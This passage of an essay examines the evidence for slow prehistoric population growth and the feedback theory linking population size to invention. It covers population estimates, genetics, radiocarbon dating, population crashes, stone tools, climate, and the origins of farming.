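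Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which bases its estimate of early human numbers on the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre of their range. Gorillas eat only plants, whereas early humans also ate meat, and animals higher up the food chain are scarcer because most of the energy in food is lost at each step. McEvedy and Jones therefore assumed one human per ten square kilometres, and found support for this in the population densities of Aboriginal Australians. They guessed that a quarter of the 68 million square kilometres open to *Homo erectus* was habitable, which gives 1.7 million people.

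They kept this total the same when *Homo sapiens* replaced *Homo erectus*. In their account, population more than doubled between 100,000 and 10,000 BC, almost entirely because people spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas. The table compares their figures with Deevey's, in millions. Deevey's last figure is calculated from a growth rate that Kremer took from him.

| Date | Deevey | McEvedy and Jones |
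|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 BC | – | 1.7 |
| 25,000 BC | 3.3 | – |
| 10,000 BC | 5.3 | 4 |

These numbers are close, given how little anyone knows, but they imply different histories. In Deevey's estimates, the forager population grows throughout the delay, and several times faster towards its end. McEvedy and Jones assume no growth for the first 200,000 years, which would rule out a purely hyperbolic account if it were a finding. Even if growth was hyperbolic over the whole period, using their figures halves the slope needed to connect 300,000 BC with 10,000 BC, from 0.26 percentage points per billion people to 0.12.

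Kremer's table combines the two sources, with 3.34 million in 25,000 BC from Deevey and 4 million in 10,000 BC from McEvedy and Jones. To avoid a false jump where the sources meet, Kremer took the growth rate between those dates from Deevey alone. That rate is 0.0031% a year, seven times the rate in the previous period. The two populations in the table would give only 0.0012%, less than three times the earlier rate. How sharply growth accelerated just before farming therefore depends on whose guess is used for the population in 10,000 BC.

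Other scholars estimate the population in 10,000 BC at 1–10 million, 2–10 million and 5–10 million. If there were a million people in 300,000 BC, the population could have grown tenfold by 10,000 BC or not grown at all.

### How later series reuse the same guesses

Several population series cover the early millennia, and they often agree, partly because their compilers borrowed from one another, as the researcher Toby Newberry explains in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*. Kremer and the economic historian Angus Maddison both used figures from McEvedy and Jones, who relied heavily on estimates that the historian Josiah Russell published in 1948. The HYDE database of past populations also uses McEvedy and Jones's figures, and Newberry describes it as essentially the same dataset as theirs, with United Nations figures for recent decades and some regional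 estimates of uncertain origin.

The alternative estimates are no better supported. Jean-Noël Biraben, who published a rival series in 1980, wrote that he drew a curve through other people's figures and extended it into the past. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in Colin Clark's series from A to D. Most got a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate rather than used data for that place and time.

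Population estimates for the first millennia of farming have been copied from source to source and rest on very little evidence. Garfinkel reported in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph. That paragraph is probably in the closing overview of McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which describes population growing slowly until 5000 BC, rising by nearly half over the next thousand years, and then doubling in each of the next three millennia. Around 1000 BC the doubling time drops to 500 years. Kremer's table follows this pattern, with 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million people at the successive dates. Seven of the 37 periods in his regression start from these figures.

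McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their figures were uncertain, calling the details "disputable" and joking that they had only occasionally made numbers up.

McEvedy and Jones's figure for 1 CE, 170 million, has a different problem, which is that they chose it partly to fit an expected growth curve. The five earlier estimates that Durand collected average nearly 300 million. McEvedy and Jones went lower mainly because of their study of the Roman world, where they thought the case against higher numbers was strong. They also argued that 170 million fits better on the rising curve that, in their view, everyone accepts as the shape of human population growth. They suspected that Deevey had read his figure for that date, 133 million, off a graph in the same way.

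This is circular if someone then uses the figures to infer the curve's shape. A low population estimate for 1 CE makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it, giving the appearance of acceleration. With 300 million people in 1 CE, the hyperbolic slope needed for the next 1,600 years falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

Kremer wrote that data influenced by its compilers' theories would be a worse problem than random error. He judged that McEvedy and Jones had a different theory from his, in which population rises after a major invention and then levels off, so any bias should work against his theory. His description of their view fits most of their discussion, but not their argument about 1 CE.

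### What survives bad data

Christiano accepted that much of the historical data is made up, often by people with a model of population growth already in mind, but he still thought that the acceleration over longer periods was real. In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argued that population rose fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, and that growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. He thought the early figures were bad, but not wrong by that much.

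This argument is weaker than it looks for the farming era, because it also depends on the population figure for 1 CE. Christiano calculated that if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, growth at the same rate would have multiplied it about a hundredfold over the previous 10,000 years, which he considered far more plausible.

The same reasoning is much stronger when applied to foragers. In Kremer's table, population rises 42-fold between 10,000 BC and 1 CE. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 10^47 over the 290,000 years before farming. If the true rise after 10,000 BC was only tenfold, the factor is still 10^29. Forager populations must therefore have grown far more slowly, on average, than later populations, whatever the errors in the estimates. The argument cannot show whether their growth rate rose gradually during the delay, as the hyperbolic account requires,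 or stayed near zero until something changed.

### Reading past numbers from DNA

Geneticists use shared ancestry to estimate effective population size, the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the genetic diversity people have today. Everyone carries two copies of most genes, so a population of N breeders has 2N copies of each. The chance that any two copies descend from the same copy in the previous generation is 1 in 2N, so on average you have to go back 2N generations to find their common ancestor. With 10,000 breeders and 20 years to a generation, that is 400,000 years.

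Mutations build up at a roughly steady rate, so the number of differences between two copies of a stretch of DNA shows approximately how long ago their common ancestor lived. One person's genome provides many such estimates, because parents shuffle their chromosomes when they pass them on, so different stretches have different common ancestors. If a large share of these ancestors lived in a certain period, the breeding population was probably small then.

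*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) shows how well shared ancestry can distinguish between past population sizes. Sixty copies of a gene have a 98% chance of sharing an ancestor within the last two million years if the effective population size was always 10,000, but only a 0.4% chance if it was always 100,000. The common ancestor was older than two million years for 19% of the genes examined, which is too many for a population that was always 10,000. The paper explains this by a fall in effective size from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago, but it assumes a single sudden fall and estimates only its date.

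A population can be much larger than its effective size, because many people leave no descendants and some leave far more than others. Crashes also reduce the effective size much more than they reduce the average population. Suppose a population repeatedly has a million breeders for nine generations and 10,000 for the tenth. The average is about 900,000, but the effective size is only about 92,000, because the population loses so much genetic diversity in the tenth generation. Deevey's million people could therefore have had an effective size of 10,000, especially if their numbers crashed from time to time.

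Separation between groups can also distort genetic estimates of population size. If two groups never meet, a gene copy from one and a gene copy from the other can share an ancestor only from the time of last contact or earlier. A divided population can therefore look like a large one, and groups that start to mix can look like a shrinking population. *The First Modern Human Dispersals across Africa* (2013) uses such divisions to explain why most chromosomes have common ancestors around 1.5 million years old, while the DNA that people inherit only from their mothers traces back less than 200,000 years. That gap is wider than a single well-mixed population would produce. The paper also finds it unlikely that numbers fell by more than a little when *Homo sapiens* appeared.

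More recent work suggests the same. In 2025 Trevor Cousins, Aylwyn Scally and Richard Durbin published a method that allows for ancient groups splitting and merging again. They found that everyone alive descends from two such groups, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral links across all modern humans*. If that is right, earlier estimates that treated our ancestors as one population may have mistaken changes in how often neighbouring groups had children together for changes in population size. Such changes could easily mask the rise in Kremer's table, which is only fourfold over the whole delay.

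### The claimed collapse to 1,280 breeders

Hu and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition* (2023). They concluded that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*, and stayed there for some 117,000 years. If this happened, it would be the best example we have of a human population trapped at small numbers, close to extinction for thousands of generations without dying out or recovering.

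Hu and colleagues used a summary called the site frequency spectrum instead of dating common ancestors one by one. The spectrum counts how many mutations occur in one sampled chromosome, how many in two, and so on. Their program, FitCoal, looks for a population history that would produce the observed counts. Quite different histories can produce almost the same counts, which is the weakness of this approach.

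Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, tested whether that had happened. They constructed a population history that had only a mild decline, but whose spectrum closely matched the one implied by the collapse. Then they simulated genomes from it and gave the results to three programs. Relate and MSMC2 recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal found a sharp, severe collapse that was not in the simulated history. Random noise could not have caused this error, because they had given FitCoal the exact expected spectrum.

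Deng and colleagues also noticed that, in the original result, the collapse showed up in the genomes of African populations but not in those of people from elsewhere. This is odd because the ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups should carry traces of a collapse 900,000 years ago.

Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, found that the model with the collapse fits the data worse than one without it. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the anthropologist Chris Stringer had raised a different objection when the claim first appeared, according to Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*. They argued that humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time,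 so whatever happened to our own ancestors must have had limited or brief effects on other human populations.

The original team replied in July 2026 in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They defend the collapse and argue that it fits the fossil and climate records, including the spread of early humans and a later increase in brain size. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), they also show that FitCoal calculates expected spectra faster and more accurately than other methods. Greater accuracy doesn't by itself answer the main objection, because even a perfectly calculated spectrum doesn't help in choosing between two histories that predict nearly the same one. For now the collapse is too doubtful to use as evidence about what kept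 human numbers low.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Living things take in a radioactive form of carbon that decays after they die, so archaeologists can date old charcoal, bone and seeds. A larger population lights more fires and leaves more rubbish. If archaeologists collect thousands of dates from a region and count how many fall in each century, the counts should rise and fall with the number of people.

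Several things can distort the result. Older material has had more time to rot or wash away. The curve that converts carbon measurements into calendar years has uneven stretches, which create false peaks. People may also start leaving more behind without becoming more numerous, for instance by settling down. Christiano distrusted the method for this last reason, and *Culture process and the interpretation of radiocarbon data* also warns that inferring population from such dates is far from straightforward. The technique also fails beyond about 50,000 years, so it misses more than four fifths of the delay.

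Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. After correction for lost material, the number of dates grew by 0.041 ± 0.003% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. The correction assumes that remains from the beginning of that period are about 42% as likely to survive as remains from the end. Without it, growth would be roughly 0.053% a year, so the correction doesn't change the result much.

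Zahid and colleagues compared this rate with those of other populations. Surprisingly, numbers in Europe also grew by about 0.04% a year, even though people there were farming or taking up farming in the period studied. Estimates for Australia and for North America as a whole were similar. The researchers concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and that something common to the whole species, such as global climate or human biology, must have set it.

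Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. As an independent check, they used a world population series by Klein Goldewijk and colleagues, who compile HYDE. If Newberry is right about where HYDE's figures come from, this check partly compares radiocarbon data with the same older guesses. A matching average growth rate is also a weak test of steady growth, because Kremer's series has nearly the same average between 10,000 BC and 1 CE even though its growth rate rises about thirtyfold over that period.

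The Americas may also be a poor guide to foragers elsewhere, since people had only recently arrived there and had two continents to fill. Australia is a better comparison because people had lived there for tens of thousands of years, but the Australian estimate came without a margin of error. In Britain and Ireland, the number of radiocarbon dates rises sharply around 4000 BCE, when cereal farming arrived. Zahid and colleagues allow for such spurts. In their data, populations often grew or shrank over a century more than ten times as fast as the long-run growth rate.

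Geneticists also disagree about whether population growth sped up with farming or before it. Newberry cites a 2011 study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, who found that growth became five times as fast with agriculture, while Zahid and colleagues cite genetic work in which the expansion began earlier.

If the radiocarbon result is right, it counts against the idea that more people produce more ideas, which in turn speed up population growth. The population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 18-fold over 7,000 years without any lasting acceleration, and Australia's small, isolated population grew about as fast as Europe's.

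### Why the rate cannot have lasted

A population growing at 0.04% a year doubles about every 1,700 years. The delay was long enough for about 170 such doublings, which would multiply the population by more than 10^51. Projecting this rate back from 1800 gives only a handful of people about 50,000 years ago, and Yakovenko's similar rate for early farmers gives much the same result. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the African population before then was very small. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the population had stayed so small. For most of the delay, average growth must have been far below 0.04% a year.

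Growth this slow requires births and deaths to be almost exactly balanced. Using survival rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 would double that rate. Kremer's growth rate for early foragers is about a hundred times lower than 0.04%. By the same arithmetic, that is about one more birth for every 2,000 women than in a population that isn't growing.

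The foragers anthropologists have studied are far from this balance. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) compiles birth and death rates for ten small societies, including five of hunter-gatherers with little outside contact. All ten were growing, by an average of 1.6% a year. Even at 1% a year, a hundred people would become 7.5 billion in less than two thousand years. The forager population paradox is that people living much as our ancestors did multiply quickly, although our ancestors on the whole barely multiplied.

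### Crashes as the answer

Gurven and Davison found that neither fewer births nor earlier deaths in the past would solve the problem alone. With fewer births alone, most of the ten societies would need fewer than four births per woman, which is rare where people do not limit births. With earlier deaths alone, life expectancy at birth would have to average about 22 years, and the fastest-growing societies would need one below 20, lower than in any human population on record. Ordinary good and bad years don't solve the problem either, because in most of the societies birth and death rates would have to vary more than 20 times as much as they do between one society and another.

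The remaining possibility is that catastrophes cancelled out growth. Gurven and Davison calculated how often catastrophes would have to strike to do this. In the table, a moderate crash is a year in which three times as many children and ten times as many adults die as usual. In a severe crash, five times as many children and twenty times as many adults die as usual.

| Hunter-gatherers | Growth per year | Years between moderate crashes | Years between severe crashes |
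|---|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi (southern Africa) | 0.17% | 53 | 110 |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 0.39% | 36 | 73 |
| Agta (Philippines) | 0.50% | 27 | 49 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 1.38% | 7 | 13 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 2.64% | 4 | 7 |

Severe crashes every seven years would hardly count as catastrophes, because they would be a normal part of life. Gurven and Davison therefore prefer to combine rarer crashes with lower fertility and higher everyday mortality. If the average hunter-gatherer woman had five children instead of six and everyday mortality was 20% higher, a severe crash once every 120 years would stop growth.

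There is little direct evidence for such crashes. Records and living memory go back about a century among the Hadza and Ache, and include nothing so severe and frequent. The closest parallel is the epidemics that outsiders brought to Amazonia. An average of about 30% of people died across 117 of these epidemics, and many of the affected groups were growing again within ten years. But modern foragers may have been unusually lucky. Colonial governments stopped herders from raiding the Hadza, and the Ache were expanding into new territory after a war between Paraguay and Bolivia. Anthropologists can also study only the groups that survived. In a simulation that Gurven and Davison cite, the typical local band dies out after 533 years and newcomers take over its territory.

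If population crashes caused by disasters, rather than slow invention, kept human numbers low, we could infer little from the delay about how fast foragers were learning. A band might have had good techniques and healthy children for several generations, then lost most of its members to a drought or a war.

But disasters that struck regardless of population size can't be the whole explanation, because they would have had to cancel growth almost perfectly for 290,000 years. Average growth of just 0.01% a year would have multiplied the population about four trillion times over that period, and an equal rate of decline would have reduced a million people to one in about 140,000 years. The balance could last that long only if deaths rose, or births fell, when people became more numerous. Famine and fighting over land work this way. The population would then repeatedly rise and crash below a limit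 set by land and technique, and its long-run trend would still depend on how fast people raised that limit.

Crashes would still slow the loop. If they kept the population, on average, at half the number that existing techniques could feed, there would be half as many inventors and every stage would take twice as long, just as it would if Jones's societies halved the share of people who invent. Some knowledge would also be lost when bands died out. If disasters later became rarer, the population would rise without any new invention, and the growth rate would jump for a reason outside the model.

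Archaeologists have found a few population crashes that might help to distinguish the effects of crowding from bad luck. In *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia*, Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2019) used radiocarbon dates to trace the number of foragers in Spain and Portugal. The population grew exponentially as the last ice age waned, then shrank around the time the ice age ended. The timing suggests climate was responsible, but after centuries of growth people would also have been short of space. Among early farmers elsewhere in Europe, booms and busts do not coincide with changes in climate, which makes crowding or conflict a more likely cause there.

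## Tools, climate and the start of farming

Foragers left little evidence of their numbers but many stone tools, which offer a separate check on whether people kept learning during the delay. If land's share of output was one third and population rose from one million to four million between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, Kremer's model implies that technology improved by only 59%, and by less if people also settled new land. The model is therefore consistent with long periods without visible change in tools. Tools that never improved would count against it, as would a sudden improvement late in the period for a reason unrelated to population.

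### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured tool complexity by counting the steps needed to make each tool. They compared 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*. For a baseline, they used tools that people or animals can make without inherited know-how, including the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the work of volunteers who had never shaped stone, and the results of striking stones at random.

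The baseline tools took one to six steps to make. Until about 1.8 million years ago, our ancestors' tools took two to four steps. From then until about 600,000 years ago they took four to seven, barely more than the baseline. After that they took 5 to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault conclude that people relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Cumulative culture is knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone.

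Early humans began passing down knowledge about 600,000 years ago, some 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens*, so our species probably had this ability from the start. Neanderthals probably had it too, since their tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

The exact date is less certain. In an earlier study, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) analysed 1,197 collections of tools and found that by about two million years ago, toolmakers had surpassed what random flaking can achieve. Paige could not date the later acceleration precisely, because many sites are poorly dated and recent ones are over-represented. Rope, nets and wooden tools might push the date back, but they rarely survive. All these corrections would make cumulative culture older, so they are consistent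 with the claim that early *Homo sapiens* already had it.

The study is less informative about progress during the delay itself. Its latest group of tools covers 600,000 years and includes some made after farming began, such as a blade from Finland about 10,000 years old that took nearly twenty steps. The number of steps also shows only how much a tool's maker had to learn, so a tool that took more steps did not necessarily bring in more food.

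### A revolution, or a long assembly

In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued that people assembled the modern set of behaviours gradually in Africa and later carried it elsewhere. Archaeologists had thought that modern behaviour began suddenly 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, long after people became anatomically modern, with art, ornaments, bone tools and finely made blades appearing almost together across Africa, Europe and Asia. McBrearty and Brooks blamed this view on archaeologists' focus on Europe, and pointed out that Africans had been making blades and bone tools, processing pigment, trading over long distances and catching fish tens of thousands of years earlier. The evidence came from sites far apart in place and time, which suggested that these behaviours had accumulated gradually.

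Some of these practices are about as old as the species. McBrearty and Tryon (2006) report blades, grindstones and pigment more than 285,000 years old from the Kapthurin Formation in Kenya. The finds date to the beginning of the Middle Stone Age, which lasted in Africa until roughly 30,000 years ago.

*Farewell to Behavioural Modernity* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) describes what came next. A few basic techniques spread early and widely, including hafting (fixing a stone blade to a handle) and shaping a block of stone in advance so that a single blow would knock off a flake of a predictable form. Many other inventions date from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago, but people used them only in certain regions. The pace of invention rose again after about 100,000 years ago.

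This sequence looks like slow acceleration, which is what the feedback loop predicts. But some of the acceleration may be an illusion, because older sites are less likely to survive. Sterelny and Hiscock also offer an explanation that doesn't require more people or better brains. People can put an invention to new uses, as when glue made for hafting also holds other things together, and anyone who finds a finished tool learns that such a tool is possible. In Kremer's terms, this is a high φ. He doubted that ideas alone could drive the acceleration, but his evidence came from the twentieth century.

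In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reject the idea of a sudden revolution but also doubt that progress was steady. They find that inventions appeared at different times in different parts of Africa and lasted for different periods, with long stretches in which nothing accumulated. They argue that Africa's scattered populations took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" at which people reliably built on earlier inventions.

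The idea of a critical mass fits Roodman's equation, which includes losses, better than it fits Kremer's simple model, which has no threshold. But by the end of the delay, foragers had bows, nets and spear throwers and were on the whole better equipped than their ancestors, so they were not permanently stuck below the threshold.

### Practices that vanish and return

Blombos Cave in South Africa is a well-known example of early invention. Between about 78,000 and 71,000 years ago, people there engraved patterns on ochre, a red mineral pigment. They also made shell beads and bone tools, and heated stone before shaping it into points, according to *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105 – 90 Ka) Lithic Industries at Blombos Cave*. Such practices then became rare or disappeared in southern Africa, and became common and lasting only after about 40,000 years ago.

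Archaeologists disagree about how quickly these techniques disappeared. Some think that each of the two most inventive phases in southern Africa lasted less than 10,000 years, but *Neandertal Demise* cites newer dates from the Diepkloof site that would make both phases much longer. If the newer dates are right, people kept the techniques for longer than the usual account implies.

Sterelny and Hiscock explain that a new technique is easy to lose because only a few people can use it at first, so a few deaths or departures may end it. Children also rarely see anyone practise it, and adults are unlikely to let them play with a tool that took days to make.

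Basic skills were much less likely to be lost. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dates of Africa's oldest stone-tool sites long enough to suggest that people had ever forgotten how to make stone tools.

### Density and skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a mathematical explanation in 2004 for why groups lose difficult skills first. In his model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck. If α measures the usual loss and β measures how widely the copies vary, average skill changes in each generation by

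β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

A larger group is more likely to include an unusually good copy, which everyone in the next generation can then try to imitate. Skill improves only if N is above

e^(α/β − 0.577)

The group needs at least 84 people to avoid decline when α is five times β, 227 when it is six times β, and 616 when it is seven times β. Because the threshold depends on this ratio, a small group can keep its simple skills while losing its difficult ones.

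Because N enters through its logarithm, this is Lee's gently accelerating version of the loop if skill stands for the logarithm of technology.

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended the model to many groups that exchange members. They scattered 100 groups across a simulated landscape and gave every adult the same starting skill. Over 100 generations, children learned from a parent and could also learn from more skilled adults. They ran each simulation 100 times.

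Skill rose further where groups lived closer together or people moved more widely. Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. When the researchers made one half of the landscape ten times as densely settled as the other, the denser half stayed more skilled, even though people could cross the boundary. This supports Korotayev's point that the number of people in contact matters more than the world's total population.

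To compare the model with history, Powell and colleagues assumed that Europe had just reached the necessary density 45,000 years ago, when modern behaviour became common there. Genetic estimates put Europe's effective population at 2,905 at that time, or about one breeding person per 3,000 square kilometres. The researchers then worked out when other regions reached the same density.

| Region | Reached Europe's density (years ago) | Modern behaviour in the archaeological record (years ago) |
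|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | 90,000–70,000, then again from 40,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | about 45,000 |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | about 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | about 22,000 |

The match for Africa is impressive because the model was tuned to Europe, yet it puts modern behaviour in Africa more than 50,000 years earlier than in Europe. But its dates for Asia are about 20,000 years too early. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated Asia's population, or that groups there had too little contact. The European population estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 280 to 16,000, so the true critical density could be far from the one they used.

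The model explains the gap in Africa after about 70,000 years ago less well, because the genetic estimates show no fall in population then. Powell and colleagues reply that the method could have missed a fall, and that the climate worsened between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago. In *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change*, Ziegler, Simon and colleagues (2013) found that bursts of invention in South Africa came when the climate there rapidly became wetter. In the simulations of *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, southern Africa's population peaked about 80,000 years ago, near the time of the Blombos engravings. More rain could have fed more people, who would have invented more and forgotten less until the rain decreased.

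On that account, changes in climate drove changes in population, which in turn affected invention. Powell and colleagues also expected better techniques to support more people, but they left that effect out of their simulation. The simulation therefore shows how low population density could have limited foragers' technology, but not that foragers' own inventions eventually removed that limit.

### A late change in the brain

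According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, the archaeologist Richard Klein attributes modern behaviour to genetic mutations that changed the brain about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. If Klein is right, most of the delay passed before people could think as we do.

The African finds are the main problem for this theory, because people at Blombos were engraving ochre at least 20,000 years before the proposed mutations. Powell and colleagues add that *Homo sapiens* had already begun to spread beyond Africa by the time of those mutations. The mutations would have had to reach every population on Earth within about 45,000 years, or some peoples today would lack them. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, geneticists also found one of the proposed gene variants in Neanderthal DNA, so that variant cannot explain a change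 unique to our species.

None of this rules out a role for biology. According to Stone Pages, Powell's team accepted that a change in the brain could have contributed, and argued only that modern behaviour could have arisen without one.

The fossils better support a slower change. The people of Jebel Irhoud had large but long braincases, and Sterelny and Hiscock date the full set of modern skull features to perhaps 200,000 years later. That would be around 100,000 years ago, when the pace of invention also rose. A gradual change in the brain could have made each person more inventive, raising the constant g in Kremer's model.

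But skull shape is only indirect evidence of thought. Neanderthals also had long, low braincases, and some of their tools were more complex than those *Homo sapiens* made at the time. Sterelny and Hiscock point out that the basic techniques of the Middle Stone Age all have rare forerunners that predate our species. They argue that these techniques may have stayed rare because they took a lot of effort to learn in small groups, rather than because they were too hard to understand.

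Simple tools are also poor evidence of limited intelligence. *Continuity of the Middle Stone Age into the Holocene* reports that some Africans were still making Middle Stone Age tools after the last ice age, thousands of years after neighbouring groups had adopted newer kinds. Researchers don't attribute this to a difference between the groups' brains.

Sterelny and Hiscock conclude that social and environmental causes are enough to explain the archaeological record, though they consider it possible, perhaps even likely, that changes in the brain contributed. Their reading of the evidence is fair, but it means the feedback account lacks proof that g stayed constant. Population and braincase shape may both have changed gradually over the same period, and we cannot tell from tools which of them made people more inventive.

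### Farming in an unstable climate

A third explanation is that foragers could have farmed much earlier in a suitable climate. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene*, argue that farming was impossible in the last ice age but, in the long run, unavoidable in the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,600 years ago and continues today.

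The ice-age climate was dry over large areas, and the air held little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. Richerson and colleagues consider the climate's instability more important. Greenland's ice shows large temperature swings within centuries and sometimes within a decade or two. The swings reached much warmer places too. The sea temperature off California fluctuated by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Sediments from Italy, the Arabian Sea and the tropical Atlantic show similar patterns.

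Foragers facing a bad year can move or switch to other foods, but a village that relies on a few crops may starve. Turning wild plants into productive crops also takes many generations. In the Near East, people were gathering wild cereals about 11,000 years ago, and by 9,000 years ago the villagers of Jarmo, in the foothills of the Zagros Mountains, were growing domesticated wheat and barley. Richerson and colleagues argue that the climate would have changed before an ice-age community that started this process had made much progress.

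Once the climate settled, farming could spread even without making anyone's life better. Land supports more farmers than foragers, so farming communities grew and pushed out or absorbed their neighbours. The researchers also calculate that population grows so much faster than methods of getting food improve that foragers would always have been short of food, so they reject the idea that a shortage triggered farming. The pace of invention therefore set the pace of change. Kremer's model makes the same assumption, so a stable climate and the feedback loop could both be causes.

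In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), the economist Andrea Matranga instead stresses the seasons. He argues that the contrast between them increased around the end of the ice age, leaving foragers in the most affected places with plenty of food for part of the year and very little for the rest. They settled down to store food, and being settled made it easier to start farming. He compared past climates with when farming began in different places and found that people were more likely to invent or adopt it where the seasons differed more.

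This theory also explains why people took up farming even though the first farmers seem to have eaten less than foragers did. A steadier supply of food may have been worth eating less on average. If so, the absence of farming during the delay does not show that foragers were unable to invent it, since they may have had no good reason to farm.

### Several origins at nearly the same time

Matranga counts seven populations that invented farming independently. They lived on several continents, and all of them started after the ice age had begun to end. The Near East was first, northern China may have been almost as early, and others followed over the next few thousand years.

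Such close dates are hard to explain by population growth alone. Suppose two isolated regions have equal land and the same ability to invent, but one has two million people and the other has 1% fewer. If both follow a hyperbola with B = 1 and the slope calculated earlier for foragers, the smaller population reaches any given size about 2,000 years after the larger. If it starts 10% smaller, the delay is more than 21,000 years. The real populations must have differed by far more than 10%, and people had settled the Americas only a few thousand years before farming began there.

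The regions shared some knowledge, because the first Americans brought much of what people in Asia knew. This may explain why people in every region were capable of farming, but not why they started when they did. A change in climate is the most plausible common trigger, because it affected all the regions at once. The later start in some regions is consistent with this, since a stable climate only made farming possible and people in each region still had to develop it.

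### The warm period without farms

*Homo sapiens* had a chance to farm long before the end of the last ice age. Between roughly 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, the world was about as warm as it is now, and northern summers and winters differed even more than they did when farming began. This warm period lasted over 10,000 years, but as far as anyone knows, nobody started farming during it.

A defender of the feedback account replies that there were fewer people, with fewer ideas, during this warm period. If population grew hyperbolically with B = 1 from one million in 300,000 BC to four million in 10,000 BC, it had reached about 1.8 million by 125,000 years ago. In Kremer's model, with a land share of one third, technology at that time was about 23% less productive than just before farming.

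These differences are too small to settle the matter by themselves. With slightly less than half as many inventors, the 2,000 years between gathering wild cereals and farming at Jarmo would become about 4,300, which still fits easily into the warm period. The defender therefore needs a further assumption. One possibility is that farming, like factories in Hansen and Prescott's model, was not worthwhile until people knew enough, for example about storing, grinding and cooking seeds. The defender can also point out that most people still lived in Africa, so the Near East may have had very few people who could begin farming.

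Those who favour a late change in the brain can reply that skulls were not yet fully modern, and supporters of the climate explanation can question whether that warm period was as stable as ours. The Greenland core that Richerson and colleagues used cannot settle how stable it was, because ice flow may have disturbed the core's oldest layers.

The people of Australia and much of western North America had modern brains and more than 11,000 years of stable climate, yet many were still foragers when Europeans arrived, even in places that seem well suited to farming. Modern brains and a stable climate were therefore not enough for farming to start. Under the feedback account, Australia's small, isolated population would explain why foraging persisted there, but a lack of suitable wild plants could have had the same effect.

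## Whether larger populations invent faster: isolated societies and experiments

The feedback account holds only if large populations improve their technology faster than small ones. Societies in contact are a poor test of this because they can all eventually use the same inventions. Kremer therefore studied lands that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age.

### Five lands separated by the sea

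Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded several land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. Kremer assumes that all five began with the same technology and population density, so the larger lands had more people. If larger populations invent faster, those lands should have had better technology and denser populations by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

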